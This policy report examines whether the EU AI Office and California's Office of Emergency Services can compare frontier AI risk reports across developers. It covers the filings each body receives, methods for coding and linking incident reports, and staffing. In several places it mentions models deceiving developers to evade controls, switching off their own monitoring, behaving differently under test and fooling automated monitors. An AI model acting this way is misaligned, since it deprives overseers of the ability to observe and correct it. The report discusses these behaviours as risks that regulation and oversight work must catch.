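# Can the EU AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services analyse frontier AI risk across companies?

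## The two bodies and the reports they receive

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. They can write software, reason about chemistry or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two public bodies now receive confidential reports about them, the European Commission's AI Office and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers report on their own models, accidents and risk assessments, so each report covers one company. But many of the questions governments care about concern the whole industry, such as whether the same kind of failure is occurring in several companies' models. Cross-company analysis means answering such questions by reading several developers' reports together. How far either body can do this depends first on the law, which determines what reports it receives, how often it receives them,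 and what officials may ask for when a report lacks detail.

### Where the two bodies sit

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and is not an independent agency. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the EU's AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD's policy database entry *EU AI Office* (2026). The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces this definition beside the Act's article on the most capable models.

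Besides supervising models, the AI Office represents the Commission in international forums, works with standards bodies, commissions safety research and coordinates a network of "AI Factories", according to the OECD entry. An infographic from the Future of Life Institute (2024) also lists helping other Commission departments promote the use of AI, so the office's role includes promoting the technology as well as supervising it.

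In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the AI Office's job. It made the Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

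Cal OES is an emergency-management agency that usually handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It took on AI under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers file through a portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which is part of Cal OES. On the same page, the center offers California's public bodies free membership of a network for sharing information about cyber threats.

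### What arrives, from whom and when

| Filing | Who sends it | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new model with systemic risk | The model's provider | On knowing that a model in development will qualify | AI Act |
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | When the AI Office asks | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Safety framework | Code of Practice signatories with systemic-risk models | Within five business days of the company confirming it | Code of Practice |
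| Model report | Code of Practice signatories with systemic-risk models | By the model's release | Code of Practice |
| Serious incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Act, Article 55; Code of Practice |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if danger is imminent | SB 53, section 22757.13 |
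| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | SB 53, section 22757.12 |

Most of the European filings depend on a legal category, the "model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model falls into this category if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The risks include damage to public security, the economy or democratic processes. When deciding on a designation, the Commission can consider the model's test results, its number of users and the tools it can access, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

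Developers do not routinely file their technical documentation. *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model, including the results, and to keep this current so that they can hand it over on request. The AI Office therefore builds up a collection of these documents only if it asks for them. The article also lets the Commission set measurement methods that would make documentation "comparable and verifiable", particularly for computing power and energy use. That would make companies easier to compare, but not on the things that matter most here, such as how each company tests for dangerous abilities.

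The AI Office receives regular reports under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, calls for two documents. A safety framework describes how a company assesses and limits severe risks in general. A model report applies that method to one model and describes what the company tested, what it found, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Those that don't sign must still satisfy the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 55. Their documents need not follow the Code's outline, so if even one important provider didn't sign, the AI Office would have to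 compare documents with different structures.

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death or serious injury to someone's health; SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the definition. The Act doesn't say how many days model providers have to report an incident, but the Code gives them two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, counting from when they learn that their model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

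Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also receives separate incident reports from providers of the high-risk AI systems it now supervises. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and indicates little about how powerful the model is. The main requirements for those systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028, so most of this extra work is still to come.

Under California's enacted law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces unofficially, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones send internal-use summaries.

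Critical safety incidents come in four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

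"Catastrophic" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from one of three causes: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

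The definitions leave out many events that cause no harm. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft on its own is not reportable. Only the deception category clearly captures a warning sign before any harm has happened. These narrow definitions keep the burden on companies low and spare Cal OES many trivial reports. But an analyst looking for patterns across companies would usually want reports of near misses, because disasters should be too rare to form a pattern.

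The incident form can also contain little detail. The law requires it to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not include a cause, a severity rating or a separate field for the model's name. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must give notice within 24 hours, but that notice need not go to Cal OES. The developer can choose whichever authority fits the danger, including the police.

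Internal-use summaries are a more promising source. A company may use its strongest models internally for months before selling access to them, and these summaries cover the catastrophic risks of that use. Companies submit them every three months by default, whether or not anything has gone wrong. However, SB 53 prescribes no format, and a developer may switch to another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. Two companies' summaries may therefore cover different periods and address different questions.

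SB 53 also requires large developers to write a safety framework and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers publish these documents on their own websites, with redactions where necessary, and do not file them with Cal OES, so its analysts have the same access to them as the public.

### What the law requires and what it only permits

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to run the two reporting channels, restrict access to internal-use material to staff who need it, and review the incident reports that developers send. It may review reports from the public but does not have to. It may also pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security.

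From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. This is the closest either law comes to explicitly requiring cross-company analysis. SB 53 does not require the report to include causes, trends or recommendations, so a table of counts would arguably be enough. If developers report no incidents, there will be little to aggregate.

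Cal OES must receive and protect the internal-use summaries, which are the most regular source of confidential information about frontier AI. SB 53 does not require it to review or otherwise use them, and the annual report does not cover them. However, the law does not forbid officials from comparing them.

SB 53 gives two related tasks to state bodies other than the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General must publish an aggregated annual report on whistleblower complaints, and the Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department's review involves surveying the field, but its recommendations concern who should count as a frontier developer, not how risky their models are.

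Cal OES could also end up receiving fewer incident reports. It may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers can then follow that rule instead. The federal rule need not require any report to California. Developers would still have to send their summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

In the EU, none of the articles on developers' filings, formal demands for information, model evaluations or the Commission's own reviews requires the AI Office to produce cross-company analysis. A few duties come close. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but a list of models does not describe their risks. Article 56, as amended by the EU regulation of July 2026, requires the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings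 together the member states, to regularly monitor how far participants achieve the Code's objectives. Doing this properly would mean looking across participants, but the only publication the article requires is an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

*Article 112* in the European Commission's text sets out a long series of reviews of the law and how it is administered. By 2 August 2028, for instance, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It does not have to report whether frontier models as a group have become more dangerous.

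Article 55 arguably implies the duty. It requires providers to test their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and it is hard to judge whether one company meets that standard without knowing what its rivals do. This seems to give officials a practical reason to compare companies while checking compliance. But they have no deadline for the comparison and nobody is waiting for the result, so a busy office could easily postpone it.

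### What each body can do when a report falls short

The AI Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

*Article 91* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess that provider's compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the demand and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. To ask every developer how it measures some new risk, officials would therefore have to connect the question to each company's legal obligations. The Commission may also seek information that the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, needs for its own tasks, if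 the panel makes a reasoned request.

*Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows but does not require the AI Office to evaluate a model, either itself or through outside experts, after consulting the Board. It can do so either when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". The second ground is the best legal basis for questions that concern more than one company. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or by other means, including source code. In principle, the AI Office could run the same test on several companies' models and compare the results directly, without reconciling each company's account of its own testing.

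Both powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable powers. The agency cannot compel a developer to answer a follow-up question, open a model for testing or pay a fine. It can still ask for answers or access, and a developer that learns more about an incident may file an amended report, but the law does not require one. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds include failing to report an incident, failing to send a compliant summary and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model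 must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

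## What it takes to combine separate companies' reports

Officials still have to draw conclusions about the industry from the filings they receive, and neither law specifies how. Researchers haven't settled on a method either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions, categories and report forms differ between schemes, which limits how far incidents can be compared. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), there is no agreed way to analyse AI incident data over time.

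The work divides roughly into seven steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | Filings as they arrive | A complete file with a priority | Secure systems; staff who can recognize a dangerous event | Urgent reports wait behind routine ones |
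| Coding | Prose in each company's own terms | Entries in common fields | A codebook; subject knowledge; a second coder | Differences in wording look like differences in risk |
| Linking | Coded reports | One record per event | Search tools; a rule for counting | One event counts several times |
| Checking | A claim and the evidence for it | A rating of how far to trust it | Test engineers; access to models; computing power | Officials pass on companies' own conclusions |
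| Comparing companies | Results from each company | Results on one scale, with gaps marked | Experts in measurement; matching test conditions | Rankings reflect how companies test |
| Estimating trends | Counts of events; figures on use | A rate with a margin of error, or a decision not to give one | A statistician; data on use | Growth in use looks like growth in danger |
| Finding shared weaknesses | Causes, suppliers and safeguards | Flaws that could affect several companies | Investigators; security engineers | One company fixes a flaw and the others keep it |

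### Turning documents into comparable records

Triage means deciding which filing needs attention first and what is missing from it. If only a few dozen reports arrive each year, recognising serious incidents matters more than speed. A company might describe a model that switched off its own monitoring as an "unexpected configuration change", and an official without technical training could classify that as a routine fault. Whoever does the triage should also ask for missing details early, because investigators need records of what the users and the system did, and a company may not keep them for long.

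Coding means translating each company's prose into the same fields, such as which model failed, how it failed and how much harm followed. Even simple fields can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's incident template has an "end date" field but doesn't define it, so one company could enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. Categories also become outdated. A scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". But each revision makes new records harder to compare with old ones unless somebody recodes the old ones.

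Language models can do much of this work, and several research teams have measured how well. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label the responses to thousands of publicly reported incidents, using 32 categories. Two people then labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's answers. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, the model's overlap with the two people was 0.76 and 0.81, and their overlap with each other was 0.66. Agreement varied by category. On the hardest one, protections against conflicts of interest, the two people agreed little more than they would by chance, and the model agreed well with one of them but hardly at all with the other.

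Mengesha and colleagues got a similar result with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether an incident fitted a question about self-driving cars, the model's average agreement with people was 0.69, while people's agreement with each other was 0.56. For a question about chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But on the narrower question of whether a self-driving incident involved the right kind of harm, the model's agreement with people was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 among people. The test was small, with three or four people per question and a single run of the model. In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo was 87% accurate at identifying the actions taken to repair harm and 79% accurate at identifying who was involved.

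On this evidence, a model can draft every record while people concentrate on the serious and unusual ones. They should watch especially for dropped hedges and attributions, which are bad mistakes for a regulator because they can turn "the company believes the safeguard worked" into "the safeguard worked". Popchanovska and colleagues had a stronger model check 375 statements that GPT-5-mini had extracted from articles, and it judged 86.7% faithful to the source. Most of the others had this error.

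An easy precaution is to have several models code each report and have a person check the reports on which they disagree. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of mostly security-related incidents, used three models this way on 6,639 cases. But several models can misread a report in the same way, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the coding is right. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instruction files for programming tools, current Claude models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52.

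The incident tests used public material, mostly news reports. Company filings are more technical and more carefully worded, so each body would have to test a model on its own documents before relying on it. With a few dozen filings a year, people would need to code nearly all of them by hand to build the test set, so a model may be mainly useful as a second reader.

Linking reports means recognizing when they describe the same event. An attack using a popular model could lead to one report from the model's developer, another from a company whose product uses the model, and a third in California. In the EU, reports on models and on high-risk systems can go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate to combine the reports. Duplicates can also distort counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news stories, for US cases of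 chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, and found 77 matching entries from 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

Software can suggest which reports describe the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a small text-matching model trained on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Given a new report's title and description, the model included the correct incident in its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% when given only the title. Short descriptions worked about as well as long ones, so the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires might be enough for matching reports.

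But company filings could be harder to match, because news stories about one event tend to repeat the same names and places, while two companies may describe the same attacker in entirely different terms. Russo and colleagues also tested only how well the model ranked known incidents, so a person must still decide whether a report matches any of them. Analysts also need a rule for counting incidents, since one model failing in the same way in a thousand places could count as one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

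### Checking claims and comparing companies

A carefully coded record can still contain a false claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a reader would need to judge common safety claims, and what companies usually withhold. Suppose a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous level of help with biological weapons. To judge this, an analyst needs to know how the testers worked, what they covered, how much help would have counted as dangerous and why. Companies almost never publish the testing procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

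The AI Office can demand such material and Cal OES can only ask for it, but either office would still have to check what it receives. An analyst can rescore the model's saved answers to see whether the company marked its own test correctly, or rerun the test on the model to see whether the result holds up. Even a successful rerun can repeat the original mistake, because models can sometimes tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research in which models produced answers that fooled every automated monitor the researchers tried. Good checking therefore includes designing new tests, which takes people who understand the particular danger as well as people who can run the software.

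Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept a claim as background, but not as support for a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, if nobody outside the company can see the evidence, even in confidence. They wrote the rule for papers at a scientific conference, but it would suit a regulator too. Adding a field that records how far anyone has verified a claim takes almost no work, and it would keep companies' unchecked conclusions from becoming official findings about the industry.

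*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes continuous audits of whole companies, with a stated level of confidence in each conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under SB 53, Cal OES has to take much of what companies report on trust.

Companies' test results can be hard to compare even when every result is true. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.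 Some of the apparent gap between two companies' models is therefore probably due to differences in how they were tested. Confidential model reports should contain more detail than public ones, but analysts would still have to confirm that the settings matched.

The people whom models are compared with also vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a model reported to score "above human average" without a definition of how expert the humans were. If one company compares its model with professional virologists and another with students, the same phrase describes very different levels of danger.

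Comparing what companies promise takes much less work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks against a common list of weighted criteria. One framework scored 25% on having outsiders replicate the company's tests, because the company had promised to involve them only if it judged this necessary. An analyst needs only the framework and the list to score it. But the score measures what the company wrote, so a company that tests carefully but writes vaguely will score badly.

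Comparing the risks that companies predict with the incidents that later occur might be more informative. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used the same categories for the risks described in developers' model documentation and the harms in news reports, then calculated margins of error for the differences. The AI Office could do the same with model reports and later incident reports to learn which dangers companies as a group tend to overlook.

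### Estimating trends from a handful of incidents

Reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people are using it more, or because companies have become more willing to report. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by estimating harm and use independently. They estimate that self-driving vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crashes recorded by US authorities rose from 537 to 1,021, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

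Getting usage figures is often the hard part of combining companies' reports. For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers had to apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other company's products, because Google, the next-largest provider, had released no equivalent. A regulator with usage figures from each company could make a better estimate, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to supply these figures.

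Even with perfect figures on use, changes in risk are hard to detect from a small number of incidents. Suppose developers report 5 incidents one year and 10 the next, while use stays the same. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year. An exact test of equal rates shows that chance would then produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The doubling would therefore be weak evidence that anything had become more dangerous.

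If incidents rise from 10 to 20, the p-value is about 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold researchers commonly use. If they rise from 20 to 40, it is about 0.01. A count that starts at 5 would have to triple to 15 to meet the threshold. A year with no incidents also proves little, because even if the true average were three a year, about one year in twenty would have none.

Hiring more analysts can't remove this limit, because the uncertainty comes from how few incidents there were. A bigger team could still remove duplicates, investigate each incident more thoroughly and perhaps find some that companies had failed to report. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the incidents as independent. If a single flaw caused four of them, there is even less evidence of a general trend. Splitting the numbers by company increases the uncertainty further. Twenty incidents among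 ten developers is an average of two each, and one developer could easily have four in a year and another have one by chance.

More data would help, whether from reports of near misses, several years of records, or test results, which officials can produce in whatever quantity their budgets allow. Until then, analysts should not publish trends. The software built by Mengesha and colleagues reports no trend when either period has fewer than three matching incidents. That minimum is sensible, but it would still allow the comparison of 5 with 10, so an official annual report should probably set a higher one.

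### Finding weaknesses that several companies share

Much of the value of reading every company's filings doesn't depend on statistics. One well-understood failure at one company is enough to justify asking the others whether they have the same flaw. Suppose four developers' internal-use summaries mention the same supplier of monitoring software. Each company might reasonably rate its own risk as low, and only someone who had read all four summaries would see that a single fault in the software could make monitoring fail at all four companies at once.

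This kind of search needs information about causes, which many incident records lack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. Each entry would have to include how the agent failed, which two existing incident collections don't explicitly record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers have the documents and system access needed to find causes, but have little incentive to share everything they learn and may not use the best methods. It proposes that regulators ensure every developer analyses causes rigorously and in a comparable way. The AI Office could try to do this through its compliance powers, while Cal OES would depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

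Some dangers arise from how companies' decisions interact. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that checking each developer's compliance separately neglects harms that no single company can prevent. For example, emergency plans may each look sensible alone but together duplicate effort or leave gaps. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and public agencies would state in a standard format what they would do in a given scenario, so that a public authority could look for conflicts in advance. Mengesha also warns that keeping risk indicators up to date takes steady funding and specialist analysts, without which monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

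### How many people the work would take

This example is hypothetical, and all its hours are assumptions. Ten developers each release three models a year and together report 20 incidents to each body. In the EU, an analyst spends 120 hours on each of the 30 model reports, reading and coding it, asking follow-up questions and comparing it with other companies' reports. Each incident takes another 40 hours. The total is 4,400 hours, or 2.75 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. In California, the developers together send 40 internal-use summaries, which take 15 hours each, and the 20 incidents again take 40 hours each. The total is 1,400 hours, or about 0.9 of a full-time job.

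If the AI Office also repeats the most important tests behind ten of the 30 model reports, and a team of four spends six 36-hour weeks on each report, the work takes 864 hours per report and 8,640 in all, or 5.4 full-time equivalents. Checking a third of the model reports this way takes 2.4 times as much staff time as reading all of them. California would need no staff time for this, because Cal OES can't require access to models.

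| Assumption | EU: reading and incidents | EU: repeating tests | California: reading and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.75 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Language models halve the time for reading and incidents | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Twice as many model reports, a third of them checked | 5.0 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| 200 incidents instead of 20 | 7.25 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Two people per check instead of four | 2.75 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
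| Tests repeated for all 30 model reports | 2.75 | 16.2 | 0.9 |

*All figures are full-time equivalents.*

The conclusion that checking takes more time than reading is fairly robust. For ten checks to take less time than reading 30 reports, each check would have to take less than 360 hours, or ten working weeks for one person, compared with 24 weeks in the starting example. AI tools could plausibly achieve that for routine tests, but it seems less likely for tests that need a laboratory or new human volunteers. California's workload is most sensitive to the number of incidents, so broadening the legal definition to include near misses could multiply the work by six, though it would also improve the statistics.

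These totals leave out management, legal review and computing costs, and they are calculated as if work arrived evenly through the year. If three developers release models in the same week, just reading their reports takes 360 hours, or ten weeks of one analyst's time. The totals also don't show the mix of skills needed. California's 0.9 full-time equivalents can't simply be one analyst, because somebody who can assess a claim about biological weapons usually can't also investigate a theft of model weights or run the statistics. Either body would need part of the time of several specialists, and would have to be able to call on them when a serious report arrived.

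## The AI Office's staff, recruitment and budget

Most of the AI Office's specialists on advanced models work in its AI Safety unit, which had about 40 people in September 2026. Another 30 to 35 worked in the unit for AI regulation and compliance. These staff should be enough to read every company's reports and repeat some of the tests behind them, but they also design tests, write guidance and investigate companies. The Commission hires many of them on contracts of at most six years.

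### How many people work on advanced models

Published staff counts for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different parts of the Office. The highest comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. In answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament in June 2026, she said the whole Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

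The lowest count is in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), which reported in late July that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. This is almost certainly the AI Safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the New York Times put that unit at about 40 in September. Departures, vacancies or different counting rules could explain the small gap, which makes little difference to what the unit can do.

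The safety and regulation units together had 71 people just before the Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Subtracting the safety unit's staff leaves 30 to 35 in the regulation unit. Some of them probably work on other parts of the AI Act, such as banned uses of AI, and some do support work. The European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026), for example, advertised a support post in that unit. Between 36 and 71 people therefore work on advanced models.

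*European AI Office*, a page on the European Commission's website, lists four more units, which deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Only about half of the Office's 140 staff supervise AI companies.

The total has also grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them (Euronews, 2024). A plan from that February also included 80 recruits, but a total of only 100 (Euronews, 2024). The Commission created the Office by reorganizing an existing unit, so the May total was probably larger because it counted more existing staff.

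A year after its launch, the Office had more than 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. The news site Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. Six months after that deadline, Virkkunen gave a figure of only "more than 140" in her answer. The Commission's web page still gave the older figure of 125 in May 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

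| Date | Staff | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Over 100 | Whole Office | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | Safety and regulation units | Politis |
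| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Uuk |

If the Office started with about 60 people and had just over 140 two years later, it grew by about 40 people a year across all its units. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the European Business Review that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act but seemed to be spreading them over unrelated tasks, such as international coordination.

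### What the staff know

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. Some had worked on frontier AI before they joined. Transformer reported that the unit's first member, Jan Brauner, had been a researcher at the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two hiring rounds in 2024.

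People like these can judge whether a company's test was any good, which is the hardest skill to hire for when combining reports. But the safety unit has only 40 people to cover many subjects. The European Commission's July 2026 call for more staff, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), lists ten technical specialisms, from model security to the hardware that AI runs on. If most of the unit is technical, it has between 21 and 40 technical people, or two to four for each specialism if they are spread evenly. With cybersecurity taking a larger share, a subject such as biological weapons could easily depend on one or two people. If one of them resigned or went on leave, the Office might have nobody able to compare what several companies claim about that danger.

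The call seeks operations specialists to sort incoming communications, keep track of each company and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines, which is much of the intake work that cross-company analysis requires. Another specialism covers forecasting and trends in AI capabilities, so at least one recruit might be able to judge whether a rise in incidents is meaningful. The call doesn't explicitly mention comparing companies' reports. A manager could assign this under the broader task of monitoring the AI ecosystem and emerging risks, but could equally leave it out.

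### Contracts, pay and hiring

The Commission is filling many of these jobs with contract agents, who are temporary employees rather than permanent officials. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. A European Commission (2026) notice for a legal officer in the regulation unit sets a nine-month probationary period, which would leave only three months of the first contract after probation.

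Short contracts are a bigger problem for comparing companies over time than for handling a single case. Someone who has read several years of reports will notice when a company quietly stops running a test, or when two companies start using the same phrase for different things. The Office can write some of this down, and in its 2026 call it seeks people with experience of managing such records, but a successor will still need time to learn it. The first specialists applied through a March 2024 call for contract agents, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Anyone who started on such a contract that year will reach the six-year limit in 2030 unless they move to a different kind of post.

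Candidates for contract agent posts register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and separately tell the Commission that they are interested. When a post opens, officials search the expressions of interest for the best matches and may invite those candidates to an interview, a computer-based multiple-choice test or both. Candidates must pass the test before the Commission can hire them. The person chosen then provides evidence of their qualifications and has a medical check.

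Hiring can take most of a year. Applications for the first technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024. The Commission was still recruiting from that round on 12 December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The institute, which works to reduce risks from advanced technology, donates to Transformer's publisher, but the Commission's own dates support Uuk's account of a long wait.

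Transformer found that recent posts paid about $55,000 to $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, and foreign staff can also receive an expatriation allowance. The pay is good for Brussels, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from industry. The Office can still compete for researchers who want to work in government or who would otherwise be in universities. It will struggle more to hire people who have recently trained a frontier model, who are the most likely to spot what a company has left out of a report.

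The nationality rule may be an even bigger obstacle. Contract agents must be citizens of an EU country and know two of the EU's official languages. This excludes British and American researchers without an EU passport, who probably include many of the people with experience at the leading developers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and many of the best researchers move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

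Accounts differ on whether the Commission also favours particular countries. Transformer reported that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities had slowed hiring, though Baneth thought this was an unspoken political wish and not a fixed rule. In its notice, the European Commission encourages applications from nationals of 14 countries that are underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but it reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. An informal preference could still delay a hiring decision, but the citizenship rule excludes far more people.

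### The two leadership posts

The Office opened in June 2024 without a head of the AI Safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) cited a June report by the news site Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache, who had co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, would head the safety unit, but the post stayed empty.

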